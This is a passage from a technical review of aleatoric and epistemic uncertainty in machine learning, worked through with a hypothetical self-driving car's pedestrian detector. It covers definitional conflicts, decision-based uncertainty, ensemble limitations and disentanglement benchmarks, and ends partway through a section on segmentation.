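Shen and colleagues' 2024 repair comes closest to answering the objection. They train many ordinary models on different random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The network therefore learns from examples of disagreement, which labels alone cannot provide. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and errors. The car would still need only one pass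 per frame, but the manufacturer would have to train all the models first. The evidential network would also copy any blind spot that all the models share.

### Using the score for the car

The manufacturer may use an evidential score to trigger gentle braking or to select frames for review if it has tested the score on labelled recordings. The recordings should include kinds of image left out of training. The score should rank dangerous errors at least as well as the entropy of an ordinary softmax network, which takes almost no computation. The team also needs to record $\lambda$, the list of classes and the point at which training stopped, and to repeat the test if any of them changes.

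Such a test does not make a vacuity of 0.03 equivalent to a 3% chance of error, or show that the training data are sufficient. The analyst should also not write "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in the worksheet based only on the evidential split. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes "epistemic calibration", a direct check of whether a second-order prediction reflects the true degree of epistemic uncertainty. Until a detector passes such a check, the team can investigate a missed pedestrian by retraining with more similar images or by recording the scene with a second sensor.

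## Whether the distinction is well defined

Researchers disagree about what the numbers in the uncertainty column should measure, so a better training loss would not settle every dispute over them. Some argue that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict one another even for a perfect estimator. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the analyst chooses the label answers only part of this criticism.

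### Two certain models that contradict each other

Established definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite answers in the same case. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows this with a case where only two models remain plausible. Applied to a scene, one model might give a probability of 0 that a pedestrian is present, and the other a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means how many models are still plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. Other researchers define it by distance from the training data, so their answer depends on how many similar images the team has collected.

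The table applies these definitions to this case and two others.

| Situation | Disagreement (mutual information) | Number of plausible models | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models left, at 0% and 100% | 0.693 nats, the maximum | Near zero | Depends on the image |
| Every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible | 0.193 nats | Maximal | Depends on the image |
| Dinosaur costume, every ensemble member outputs 1% | 0 | Near zero | High |

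Only the last definition would flag the costume, and only if the network's internal features for a costume differ from those for an empty road.

The classification of aleatoric uncertainty is also disputed when the chosen type of model is too simple. Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric, because more data will not remove it, and others count it as epistemic, because a richer model would. Many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so this choice changes both numbers. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) describes a simulation with almost no noise in which a deep ensemble with a systematic error overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. An analyst who relied on those estimates would wrongly conclude that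 a better model could not fix the error.

These conflicts are between definitions, so a team can avoid them by writing down which one it uses. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this and would keep both words, provided that whoever uses them also gives a definition and a purpose.

### Conflict or ignorance

Defining epistemic uncertainty as mutual information raises another objection. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner considers every probability equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is only 0.193 nats in that case. The formula assigns the other 0.5 nats to aleatoric uncertainty, so it treats most of a completely ignorant learner's uncertainty as irreducible.

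Another property is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if a belief shifts up or down the probability scale without changing its spread. Mutual information lacks this property too, since it is much higher for two models that predict 1% and 5% than for two that predict 48% and 52%. This may be an advantage for a braking system, where the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of hitting someone matters more than the difference between 48% and 52%.

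Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. That is a fair description, but their list of properties doesn't settle which of the two an analyst should want. It also requires that epistemic uncertainty never fall when a belief spreads out around the same average. Moving from complete ignorance to an even split between 0 and 1 is such a spread, so the split must score at least as high as ignorance, which is supposed to have the highest score. Both requirements can hold only if the two cases tie, which contradicts the "near zero" that Kirchhof and colleagues derive from the same list. (Wimmer and colleagues say that mutual information violates the spreading requirement as well, but it satisfies it, because entropy is a concave function.)

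Wimmer and colleagues' objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to answer. Before training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the outcome is random. They therefore suggest treating the difference as, at best, a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

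They also tested the usual formulas on small images in 2022, using deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation. As they enlarged the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards its true value or stayed level, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. On shapes the networks had never seen, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose with the ensemble. An analyst could therefore classify the uncertainty about the same frame differently by switching estimators.

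### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) attributes much of this confusion to having only two terms for too many ideas. Researchers want to describe how unsure a model is, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how well the model predicts, and how much real outcomes vary. The paper proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss each mistake causes.

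For the car, suppose that braking for nobody costs 1 unit, driving on towards a pedestrian costs 20, and correct actions cost nothing. On the ordinary dark road, with a 3% chance of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 and braking has an expected loss of 0.97. Driving on is better. The uncertainty is defined as the expected loss of the best action:

$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a,z)],$$

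where $z$ is the true state of the road, $p$ is the model's belief about it and $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from action $a$. The dark road's uncertainty is 0.6. If the chance of a pedestrian is 50%, the car should brake, and the uncertainty is 0.5. The dark road is thus the more uncertain case for this decision, although its entropy is only about a fifth as high. Entropy and variance are special cases of the same definition, with logarithmic loss and squared error.

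The next step is to ask how far new data would lower this number. If $p_n$ is the belief after $n$ training examples and $\pi$ is the plan for collecting more, then

$$\underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} = h[p_n].$$

Suppose the 3% is an average of two equally plausible values, 1% and 5%, and unlimited labelled images of dark roads would show which is right. At 1%, the car drives on with an expected loss of 0.2, while at 5%, braking becomes slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.95. The average of these two losses is 0.575, so labelled images can remove only 0.025 of the original expected loss of 0.6.

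A different plan gives a different split. With the thermal sensor that is right 95% of the time, the car would brake when the sensor reports a person and drive on otherwise, which would reduce its expected loss to about 0.08. Labelling can therefore reduce the same uncertainty by 4% and buying the sensor can reduce it by 87%, so the definition has to include the plan.

In this framework, mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data will eventually remove. A model that considers every bias of a coin equally plausible has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. If the coin always lands heads, enough tosses will remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the next one, and if the coin is fair they will remove none. In the paper's comparison, choosing training examples by mutual information still worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even though mutual information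 was the worse estimate of the long-run reduction. This is probably because it better tracks how much the model will learn from the next few examples.

One difficulty with the decision-based approach is that someone has to defend the ratio of 20 to 1. Another is that nobody can collect unlimited data, so the paper recommends estimating the benefit of a limited amount. The definition also relies on the probabilities the model assigns. If the detector gives the person in the dinosaur costume a probability of 0.1%, the uncertainty is 0.02 and the car drives on. The paper therefore requires checking models against outside evidence.

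### When more data never help

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition is inconsistent with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses a problem with two regions. All training examples come from the first region, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In the second region, every label equals a hidden bit $J$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

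A thermal camera gives a practical version. Some show warm objects as white and others show them as black. Suppose the manufacturer adds one without knowing which convention it uses, and the network has trained only on ordinary images. It can give only a 50% probability that a white patch is warm. Ordinary images contain no information about the convention, so for any number $n$ of them,

$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) = \log 2 \approx 0.693 \text{ nats},$$

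where $Y_\star$ is the answer for the thermal image and $D_n$ is the training data. Someone who knew the convention would have no doubt at all, so by the usual measure the whole uncertainty is epistemic. But no quantity of the same data reduces it, so by Kendall and Gal's definition it must be aleatoric. Calling it aleatoric makes little sense either, since a single labelled thermal image removes it.

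Young's solution is to divide uncertainty into three kinds, according to which data would remove it.

| Kind | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No additional training data | A person beyond the headlights, seen only by the ordinary camera |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | People under large umbrellas, if ordinary recordings include some |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The thermal camera's convention |

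The dinosaur costume could be in either of the last two rows. Suppose one frame in ten million from ordinary driving shows such a costume, and a single labelled example would remove the uncertainty about it. After $n$ frames, the expected uncertainty is $(1-10^{-7})^n \log 2$. A million frames would leave 0.627 of the original 0.693 nats, and a hundred million would leave almost none. Young shows more generally that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rare case. If the team can collect only a million frames, it should hire someone to cross a test track in a costume.

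More of the same data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that a new observation $Z$ reduces it on average by

$$I(J;Z \mid D_n) - I(J;Z \mid Y_\star, D_n).$$

The first term is the information the observation gives about the hidden factor $J$, and the second is the information it would give about $J$ to someone who already knew the answer. Suppose $J$ and the answer are independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing $J$ would not help predict the answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. After the reading, knowing $J$ would determine the answer, so the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.693 nats. In Young's simulation of a smoother problem, it rose much less, from 0.0115 nats with two training examples to 0.0145 with 32.

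Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some kind of data. That reading removes the contradiction, but the analyst then has to specify which data would reduce the uncertainty. Engineers who respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more ordinary frames are still using the older definition.

Young also warns that a network in this position passes every calibration test. This is true on average over both possible conventions, since a prediction of 50% is then right half the time. But the manufacturer's camera uses only one convention, so the manufacturer could detect the problem with a handful of labelled thermal images, though not with a test set of only ordinary images.

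### Why training can remove disagreement

An ensemble may not detect this kind of uncertainty. Young tested a noisier version of the two-region problem, in which labels in the second region match the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, however many examples come from the first region. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and measured the disagreement among the networks. It fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, although the true uncertainty had not changed.

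This is because the best single prediction is a compromise. In Young's theorem, networks train on many simulated versions of the problem, each with its own hidden bit. Nothing in the input reveals the bit, so a network that always outputs 50% has an average log loss of 0.693, while one that always outputs 10% has a loss of 1.204. Training therefore leads every member to 50%. An ensemble that correctly represented the uncertainty about the bit would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%, and its mutual information would be 0.368 nats.

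The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that no other prediction has an equally low loss, and that training approaches it from almost any random start. It also assumes that the disagreement measure changes smoothly and equals zero when all members agree, as mutual information does. These assumptions suit systems trained on many simulated tasks, but a pedestrian detector trains on one fixed dataset, which many different networks may fit equally well.

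For this second situation, Young analyses linear models with more weights than training examples. The members start from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, and training changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training examples. The rest keep their random starting values. The ensemble's variance for a new input $x_\star$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2,$$

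where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that the training examples say nothing about. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance has $\tau^2$ in place of $\alpha^2$. Doubling the initial scale therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty without any new evidence. Ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensembles depended on their starting values in a similar way.

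Measurements on ordinary networks are mixed. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process graphs, such as a map of connected traffic sensors. Independently trained ensemble members made very similar predictions, even on shifted data where errors grew. On such data, the ensemble improved log-likelihood by less than 3% over a single network. Jain and Bates reported more favourable results for ensembles, but their comparison with reweighted training data cannot detect mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

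### Uncertain weights and settled predictions

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, describes a different kind of uncertainty that unlimited data cannot remove. A network with more units than it needs can represent the same function in many ways. For example, a single unit with an input weight and an output weight of 1 might output $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 0.6 and the other with both equal to 0.8. For positive $x$, their contributions add up to $0.36x + 0.64x = x$, and otherwise both are 0, so the output is unchanged and data cannot distinguish the two versions. The usual penalty on large weights does not favor either version, because the sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases.

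Rügamer proves that the weights of a network with one hidden layer remain uncertain even when the data have completely determined the function, because different weights can produce the same function. In simulations with networks of the right size, the variance of the predictions vanished as the training set grew, while the uncertainty about the weights remained constant. This uncertainty remained because swapping two units changes the list of weights but not the function.

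This would not affect whether the car brakes, since every version of the network gives the same output. But the definition based on the number of plausible models makes sense only if the analyst counts different functions rather than sets of weights. It also matters for methods that work on the weights directly. In one of Rügamer's experiments, a network had to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and the leftover uncertainty distorted the estimates of which weights were important. Correcting for it improved learning.

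### What the two words can still do

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), though critical of the distinction, reviews a recent defence of it, which holds that the split is relative to a stated modelling setup. This works reasonably well for the pedestrian detector. The label "epistemic" alone could lead the team to collect the wrong images. If the uncertainty is instead described as "reducible by thermal recordings, but not by more frames from the present camera", the team knows what to try and can check whether it worked.

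Sometimes the team doesn't need to label uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recommends starting from the task and describes methods that combine two checks. One checks whether an input is far from the training data, the other measures the classifier's uncertainty, and either can stop the system from relying on the prediction. The car could use both to trigger gentle braking without the team deciding which kind of uncertainty each one measures.

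The defence is harder to apply to components built on language models, because they can change their own inputs by asking questions. Suppose the car has a voice assistant, and a passenger in a city with two stations says "take me to the station". The words alone do not determine the destination, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for this input, but the assistant can reduce it by asking which station the passenger means. Kirchhof and colleagues use conversations like this to argue that the label depends on whether one looks at the present moment or at what the assistant could do next.

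Published definitions conflict. If both stations are equally likely and the assistant would know what to do in either case, asking removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this reduction epistemic because an available experiment achieves it. They point out that Hou and colleagues labelled the same quantity aleatoric in 2024 while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) likewise reserves "aleatoric" for doubt about what the user wants, and uses "epistemic" for doubt that remains once the goal is clear. Its system asks the user to resolve the first kind and checks facts, rules or the state of the environment to resolve the second. An assistant built on either definition would ask the passenger, so the conflict does little harm if each team states which definitions it uses.

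The choice of estimator can do more harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a deployed language model is usually a single trained network. With only one model, the mutual information is zero, so the standard formula classifies all uncertainty as aleatoric. Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether a station entrance is open on Sundays and gives each answer a probability of 50%. This produces 0.693 nats of "aleatoric" uncertainty, the same score as for the ambiguous request. But the passenger probably doesn't know the opening hours, so the assistant should look them up.

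Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on two categories. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness from sampling the output. The assistant could respond to these by asking the passenger, consulting a timetable, and making the sampling less random, respectively. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a test that could show whether such categories help. Half the tasks deliberately omit information, and the system has to notice the gap and ask.

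Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to propose a possible source of uncertainty before anyone can test whether an experiment reduces it. They call the uncertainty that remains after the available experiments "effectively aleatoric". The same limit applies to the pedestrian detector, whose uncertainty about costumes could be classed as effectively aleatoric if nobody had thought of costumes.

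## Checking whether two estimates measure different things

A team that has defined "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still has to check that the detector's two scores match those definitions. The most direct way is to change one source of uncertainty, retrain the network and see how both scores respond. The team can also compare each score with outside evidence, and the two scores with each other.

### Running the checks

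For the pedestrian detector, the checks are easiest to run on image crops labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

The team **adds label noise** by shuffling the labels of some of the crops, then retrains and averages both scores over a fixed set of test crops. The images are unchanged but no longer determine their labels, so the aleatoric score should rise and the epistemic score should hardly move. Suppose a fifth of the crops show a pedestrian, every crop is clear enough to label with certainty, and the team shuffles half the labels. A crop with a pedestrian is now labeled "pedestrian" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an empty crop with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The average entropy of the labels rises from zero to 0.2 × 0.673 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.39 nats, and a good aleatoric score should rise by about as much.

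The team retrains on three quarters, half and a quarter of the crops. As the data shrink, the epistemic score should rise and the aleatoric score should stay level, a pattern that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also illustrates. The number of training steps has to stay the same, so a network with a quarter of the crops needs four times as many passes through them. De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, found that with fewer steps networks underfit, which raises the aleatoric score. The team can also remove every pedestrian with an umbrella from the training data and check whether the epistemic score rises specifically for pedestrians with umbrellas.

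The team can also check the two scores against outside evidence. Several annotators label each test crop, and the team calculates the rank correlation between the aleatoric score and the entropy of the annotators' votes. A rank correlation is 1 if the crops are in the same order on both measures, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The team then uses the AUROC to measure how well the epistemic score separates familiar from out-of-distribution images. It should repeat both comparisons with the scores swapped. If the two scores do equally well in each comparison, this check gives no reason to give them different names.

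**Correlate the two scores.** Finally, the team calculates the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores over the test crops.

The two retraining checks are the strongest evidence, because the team knows what it changed. De Jong and colleagues point out that annotators can disagree about a crop because a detail is hard to spot, even though the image contains the answer. Annotators can also agree on the wrong answer, as on the dark road. Blurring an image to make it out-of-distribution also hides pedestrians, so the aleatoric score should rise along with the epistemic one. A new kind of object is a cleaner test, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal score for telling in-distribution from out-of-distribution images depends only on how common an image is in each set, not on whether the model gets it wrong.

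### The 2024 benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the comparisons with outside evidence on a large scale. They reimplemented nineteen methods, converted the methods' outputs into scores in up to fourteen ways, and tested them on thirteen tasks. They used ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), although one method was too unstable for ImageNet. The baseline was a single network with ordinary training.

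| Measurement on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between paired aleatoric and epistemic scores | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Correlation that the benchmark treats as inevitable | At most 0.45 |
| Rank correlation with annotator disagreement | 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods |
| AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones | Within 0.014 of the baseline for most methods; evidential methods clearly better |
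| Rank correlation between two specialised scores | 0.15 |

The first row covers the twelve methods that yield paired scores through the entropy decomposition. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric and epistemic scores had a correlation of at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet. The aleatoric score was almost always better than the epistemic score at detecting corrupted images, though this may be partly legitimate, since corruption removes information and so can raise aleatoric uncertainty too. The epistemic score tracked annotator disagreement notably well, although the aleatoric score is the one meant to capture it.

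The two specialised scores were the baseline's entropy and the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for the nearest class, allowing for the usual spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement and was the best detector of corrupted images. But it was also the only method trained on corrupted images, at the same severity as in the test. Its lead disappeared at the next level of severity, and it did worse than the baseline at the two highest levels. A score tuned to recognise blur may therefore not help with other kinds of unfamiliar input, such as a dinosaur costume.

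The evidential methods were better at finding errors, but their networks were less accurate. When Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy, the advantage disappeared. They also measured each network's accuracy on the images left after it withheld its most uncertain predictions. Nearly all methods performed similarly on this task, and only a few beat the baseline. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling greatly improved calibration, though neither had ranked errors better than the baseline.

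A manufacturer can't simply adopt the method that ranks first in such a benchmark, because the rankings depend on the dataset. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 was at most about 0.5, and for annotator disagreement it was 0.08. On ImageNet, the scores also continued to separate wrong predictions from right ones when heavy corruption cut accuracy to below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 they deteriorated along with the accuracy.

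### Why some correlation is expected

Ambiguous images are often also rare. Mucsányi and colleagues found this in ImageNet, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, gives the same reason for expecting some correlation between the two estimates. A network has more to learn about rare images, so both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same inputs.

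Suppose the pedestrian detector's test set has 1,000 frames, and that both scores are perfect but can only be "low" or "high".

| | Common in training (low epistemic) | Rare in training (high epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (low aleatoric) | 850 | 50 |
| Ambiguous (high aleatoric) | 50 | 50 |

The correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{850 \times 50 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{900 \times 100 \times 900 \times 100}} = 0.44,$$

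although neither score has made a single mistake. A pair of scores with a correlation of 0.95 on these frames must be wrong somewhere. So must a pair with a correlation of zero.

Two scores can have a low correlation even if one of them measures nothing. If the team replaced the epistemic score with random numbers, its correlation with the aleatoric score would be close to zero. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore define scores as disentangled when each score correlates strongly with its own kind of true uncertainty and weakly with the other kind. They take a very high correlation between the scores to rule out disentanglement, which is correct unless the true uncertainties are correlated just as strongly.

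Their figure of 0.45 is meant to show how strongly the true uncertainties are correlated in ImageNet. They obtained it by correlating annotator disagreement with the models' own epistemic scores, so one side of the comparison is still an estimate. The annotators' votes also contain noise and many ties, which tend to lower any correlation with them. The true correlation could be higher than 0.45, though it would have to be much higher to explain values of 0.9 and above.

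### Changing one kind at a time

De Jong and colleagues avoid this problem by using the two retraining checks. They first published the work in 2024 as *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?*, and a 2026 revision extends it to ImageNet and to pretrained networks. In the main experiments, they trained on seven dataset sizes from 1% to 100% and eleven levels of label noise from 0% to 100%. For each check, they correlated the average score with the error rate. If $a$ is the aleatoric score and $e$ the epistemic score, the *uncertainty disentanglement error* is

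$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{\text{noise}}(a)-1| + |r_{\text{data}}(e)-1| + |r_{\text{data}}(a)| + |r_{\text{noise}}(e)|\Big),$$

where $r_{\text{noise}}$ and $r_{\text{data}}$ are the correlations with the error rate in the two checks. Zero is perfect. If both scores were copies of the total uncertainty and followed the error rate exactly, all four correlations would be 1 and the result would be 0.5.

The table gives the four terms for deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition.

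| Requirement | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric score follows label noise | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Epistemic score follows loss of data | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Aleatoric score ignores loss of data | 0.90 | Over 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Epistemic score ignores label noise | 0.31 | Over 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

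On ImageNet, the epistemic score passed both of its checks, which is better than the 2024 correlations would suggest. The aleatoric score failed in all three columns because it changed with the amount of training data. The pretrained ensemble did worse than using the total uncertainty for both scores would have done. This matters to a manufacturer that starts from a pretrained network. It may also explain part of the 2024 result, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet.

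The direction of the failure varies. In the first column, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew. Mucsányi and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on 10%, 50% and 100% of the same dataset, and its aleatoric score fell from 0.235 to 0.084 nats while its epistemic score fell from 0.161 to 0.037. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, so a team should set and record its schedule before the test.

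De Jong and colleagues also tested an alternative to the entropy decomposition, in which the network predicts a variance for its raw outputs. This alternative had a higher error than the entropy decomposition in 15 of 16 comparisons. With a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, its epistemic score had a correlation of 0.996 with label noise, although it should not track label noise. They name deep ensembles as the best method overall, but Flipout, which adds random changes to the weights, had a lower average error over four smaller datasets (0.36 against 0.43). Flipout's aleatoric score responded poorly to label noise on CIFAR-10, so a method with a low average error can still estimate one component poorly.

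The test can use fewer than eighteen settings, since four dataset sizes and four noise levels gave results within about 0.05 of a ten-step version. Both checks share the full, clean dataset, so the team needs seven training conditions, or 35 networks for an ensemble of five. The noise levels should stop at about 75%, because shuffling every label leaves nothing to learn. The team also needs to confirm that removing data changes accuracy, and use smaller training sets if it doesn't.

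A good result applies to averages over a dataset. De Jong and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for an individual image. An analyst with one recording of a missed pedestrian would want a correct split for that recording.

### A detector study with correlations near zero

Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, report much lower correlations for a task close to the car's. They tested eight object detectors on videos of pedestrians and dancers and found correlations with absolute values between 0.011 and 0.082, though another set of results in the same paper goes up to 0.197. The epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest of five related detectors to 0.24 for the largest. They interpret this as larger models having fewer gaps.

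The aleatoric score is a Mahalanobis distance from the average features of a calibration set. Mucsányi and colleagues used a closely related distance for epistemic uncertainty and found it unrelated to annotator disagreement. Kumar and colleagues argue that their version responds to blur and occlusion but not to gaps in training. Their main evidence is that the score rises when boxes are badly placed, with a correlation of 0.48 in one video, but a score for total uncertainty should rise then too. A person in a dinosaur costume could easily have features far from the average, and the system would then treat a training gap as a bad image.

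The epistemic score is a weighted sum of three measurements: how sparse the neighbouring examples are in feature space, how far the local pattern of features has collapsed into a few directions, and how much the features change between layers. Kumar and colleagues choose the weights partly to reduce the correlation with the aleatoric score. The average correlation was 0.23 with equal weights and 0.047 with tuned weights. Because the near-zero correlation is a result of this tuning, it is weak evidence that the scores measure different kinds of uncertainty.

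The weights also make it harder to compare detectors of different sizes. In one dataset, the change between layers received 78% of the weight for the smallest detector and 34% for the largest, so their epistemic scores don't measure quite the same quantity. A larger model may well have less epistemic uncertainty, but retraining one detector on less data would be a more direct test.

The scores can still be useful for reducing computation. The system switched between small and large detectors from frame to frame, choosing a larger one mainly when the epistemic score was high. This used 58% less computation than always running the largest detector, while a version based on total uncertainty used 45% less. Box placement changed by only 0.4%. What the scores are called matters little for this purpose, but an analyst could not use them to decide between a new camera and more training images.

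### Better tests since 2024

Aleatoric and epistemic scores can be highly correlated even when they come from separate methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods and found rank correlations of up to 0.91. Some papers still treat a correlation near zero as success, including *HybridFlow* (2025), which predicts continuous quantities.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains each score in its own part of the network, the epistemic score on prediction error and the aleatoric score on label ambiguity. The correlation between the two scores fell substantially on five benchmarks. The aleatoric score tracked ambiguity, while the epistemic score was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data. This approach needs labels that record ambiguity. In *Credal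 Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric score followed human disagreement only on datasets with such labels.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods by how well the epistemic score identifies *regret*, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. They estimated the best predictor from repeated human labels. Some methods ranked first on this test and last on out-of-distribution detection or another standard task, or the reverse. The researchers also propose replacing the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores with a "Pareto gap", which measures whether weighted sums of the two scores can rank inputs in the same order as weighted sums of the true uncertainties.

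Real images never come with their true uncertainties, so in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real inputs from 13 tables of data and generated the answers. This let them calculate both kinds of uncertainty and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model of functions, came closest. Most of the others tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed the model's own systematic error. A manufacturer could use the same approach by rendering street scenes with a known chance of a hidden pedestrian, although good results on rendered scenes would not prove that the scores work on real streets.

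### What to record if the check fails

The worksheet entry depends on which check failed.

| Result | Entry in the worksheet |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise with label noise and with loss of data | Treat both as total uncertainty and write "undetermined" for the kind |
| The epistemic score passes both retraining checks, the aleatoric score fails one | Keep the epistemic score, and do not read the aleatoric score as a property of the image |
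| The scores are hardly correlated but fail the retraining checks | Name each score after its formula, for example "distance from average features" |
| The scores are strongly correlated but pass the retraining checks | Keep both names and record how often ambiguous images in the test set are also rare |

The team should record the four retraining correlations separately, since an average can hide a failure. It should also record the network version, any pretraining, the training schedule and the test images. It should then reopen every worksheet row where the failed score was used to decide the kind of uncertainty and, where possible, determine the kind by retraining or with a second sensor.

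## Uncertainty in driving perception: segmentation, depth and detection

The checks so far treat an uncertainty score as one number for one image or crop. A network that processes an image of a whole street produces many more numbers, and an analyst must know which of them could have signalled a missed pedestrian. Camera-based driving systems commonly perform three tasks. In *semantic segmentation*, the network gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "person". In *depth estimation*, it gives every pixel a distance. In *object detection*, the task of the invented car's network, it outputs a list of boxes.

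### Segmentation: a label for every pixel

The dangerous deviation in segmentation is "other than", where the network labels a person's pixels as road. Kendall and Gal's 2017 aleatoric estimates were high far from the camera and at the edges of objects, where a single pixel can cover both a person's coat and the road. In one of their street scenes, the network failed to recognise a footpath. The epistemic estimate rose there but the aleatoric estimate did not, so an analyst with only the aleatoric map would have had no warning.

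To estimate the aleatoric part, Kendall and Gal had the network output a mean and a variance for each raw class score. They drew many random sets of scores with those means and variances and averaged the softmax results. This takes little time, because only the last step has to run again for each set. For the epistemic part, they used Monte Carlo dropout.

Engineers can now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, added a small decoder to the image encoder of one such model, SAM2. They trained it on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities, and compared an ordinary network with four uncertainty methods. Two of the methods are test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and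 rescaled copies of the image, and a sub-ensemble, which shares one encoder among several decoders, in this case ten.

| Method | Overlap with true areas | Calibration error: clear / rain / fog | Wrong pixels flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.6% | 1.0% / 5.1% / 3.1% | 76% | 59 ms |
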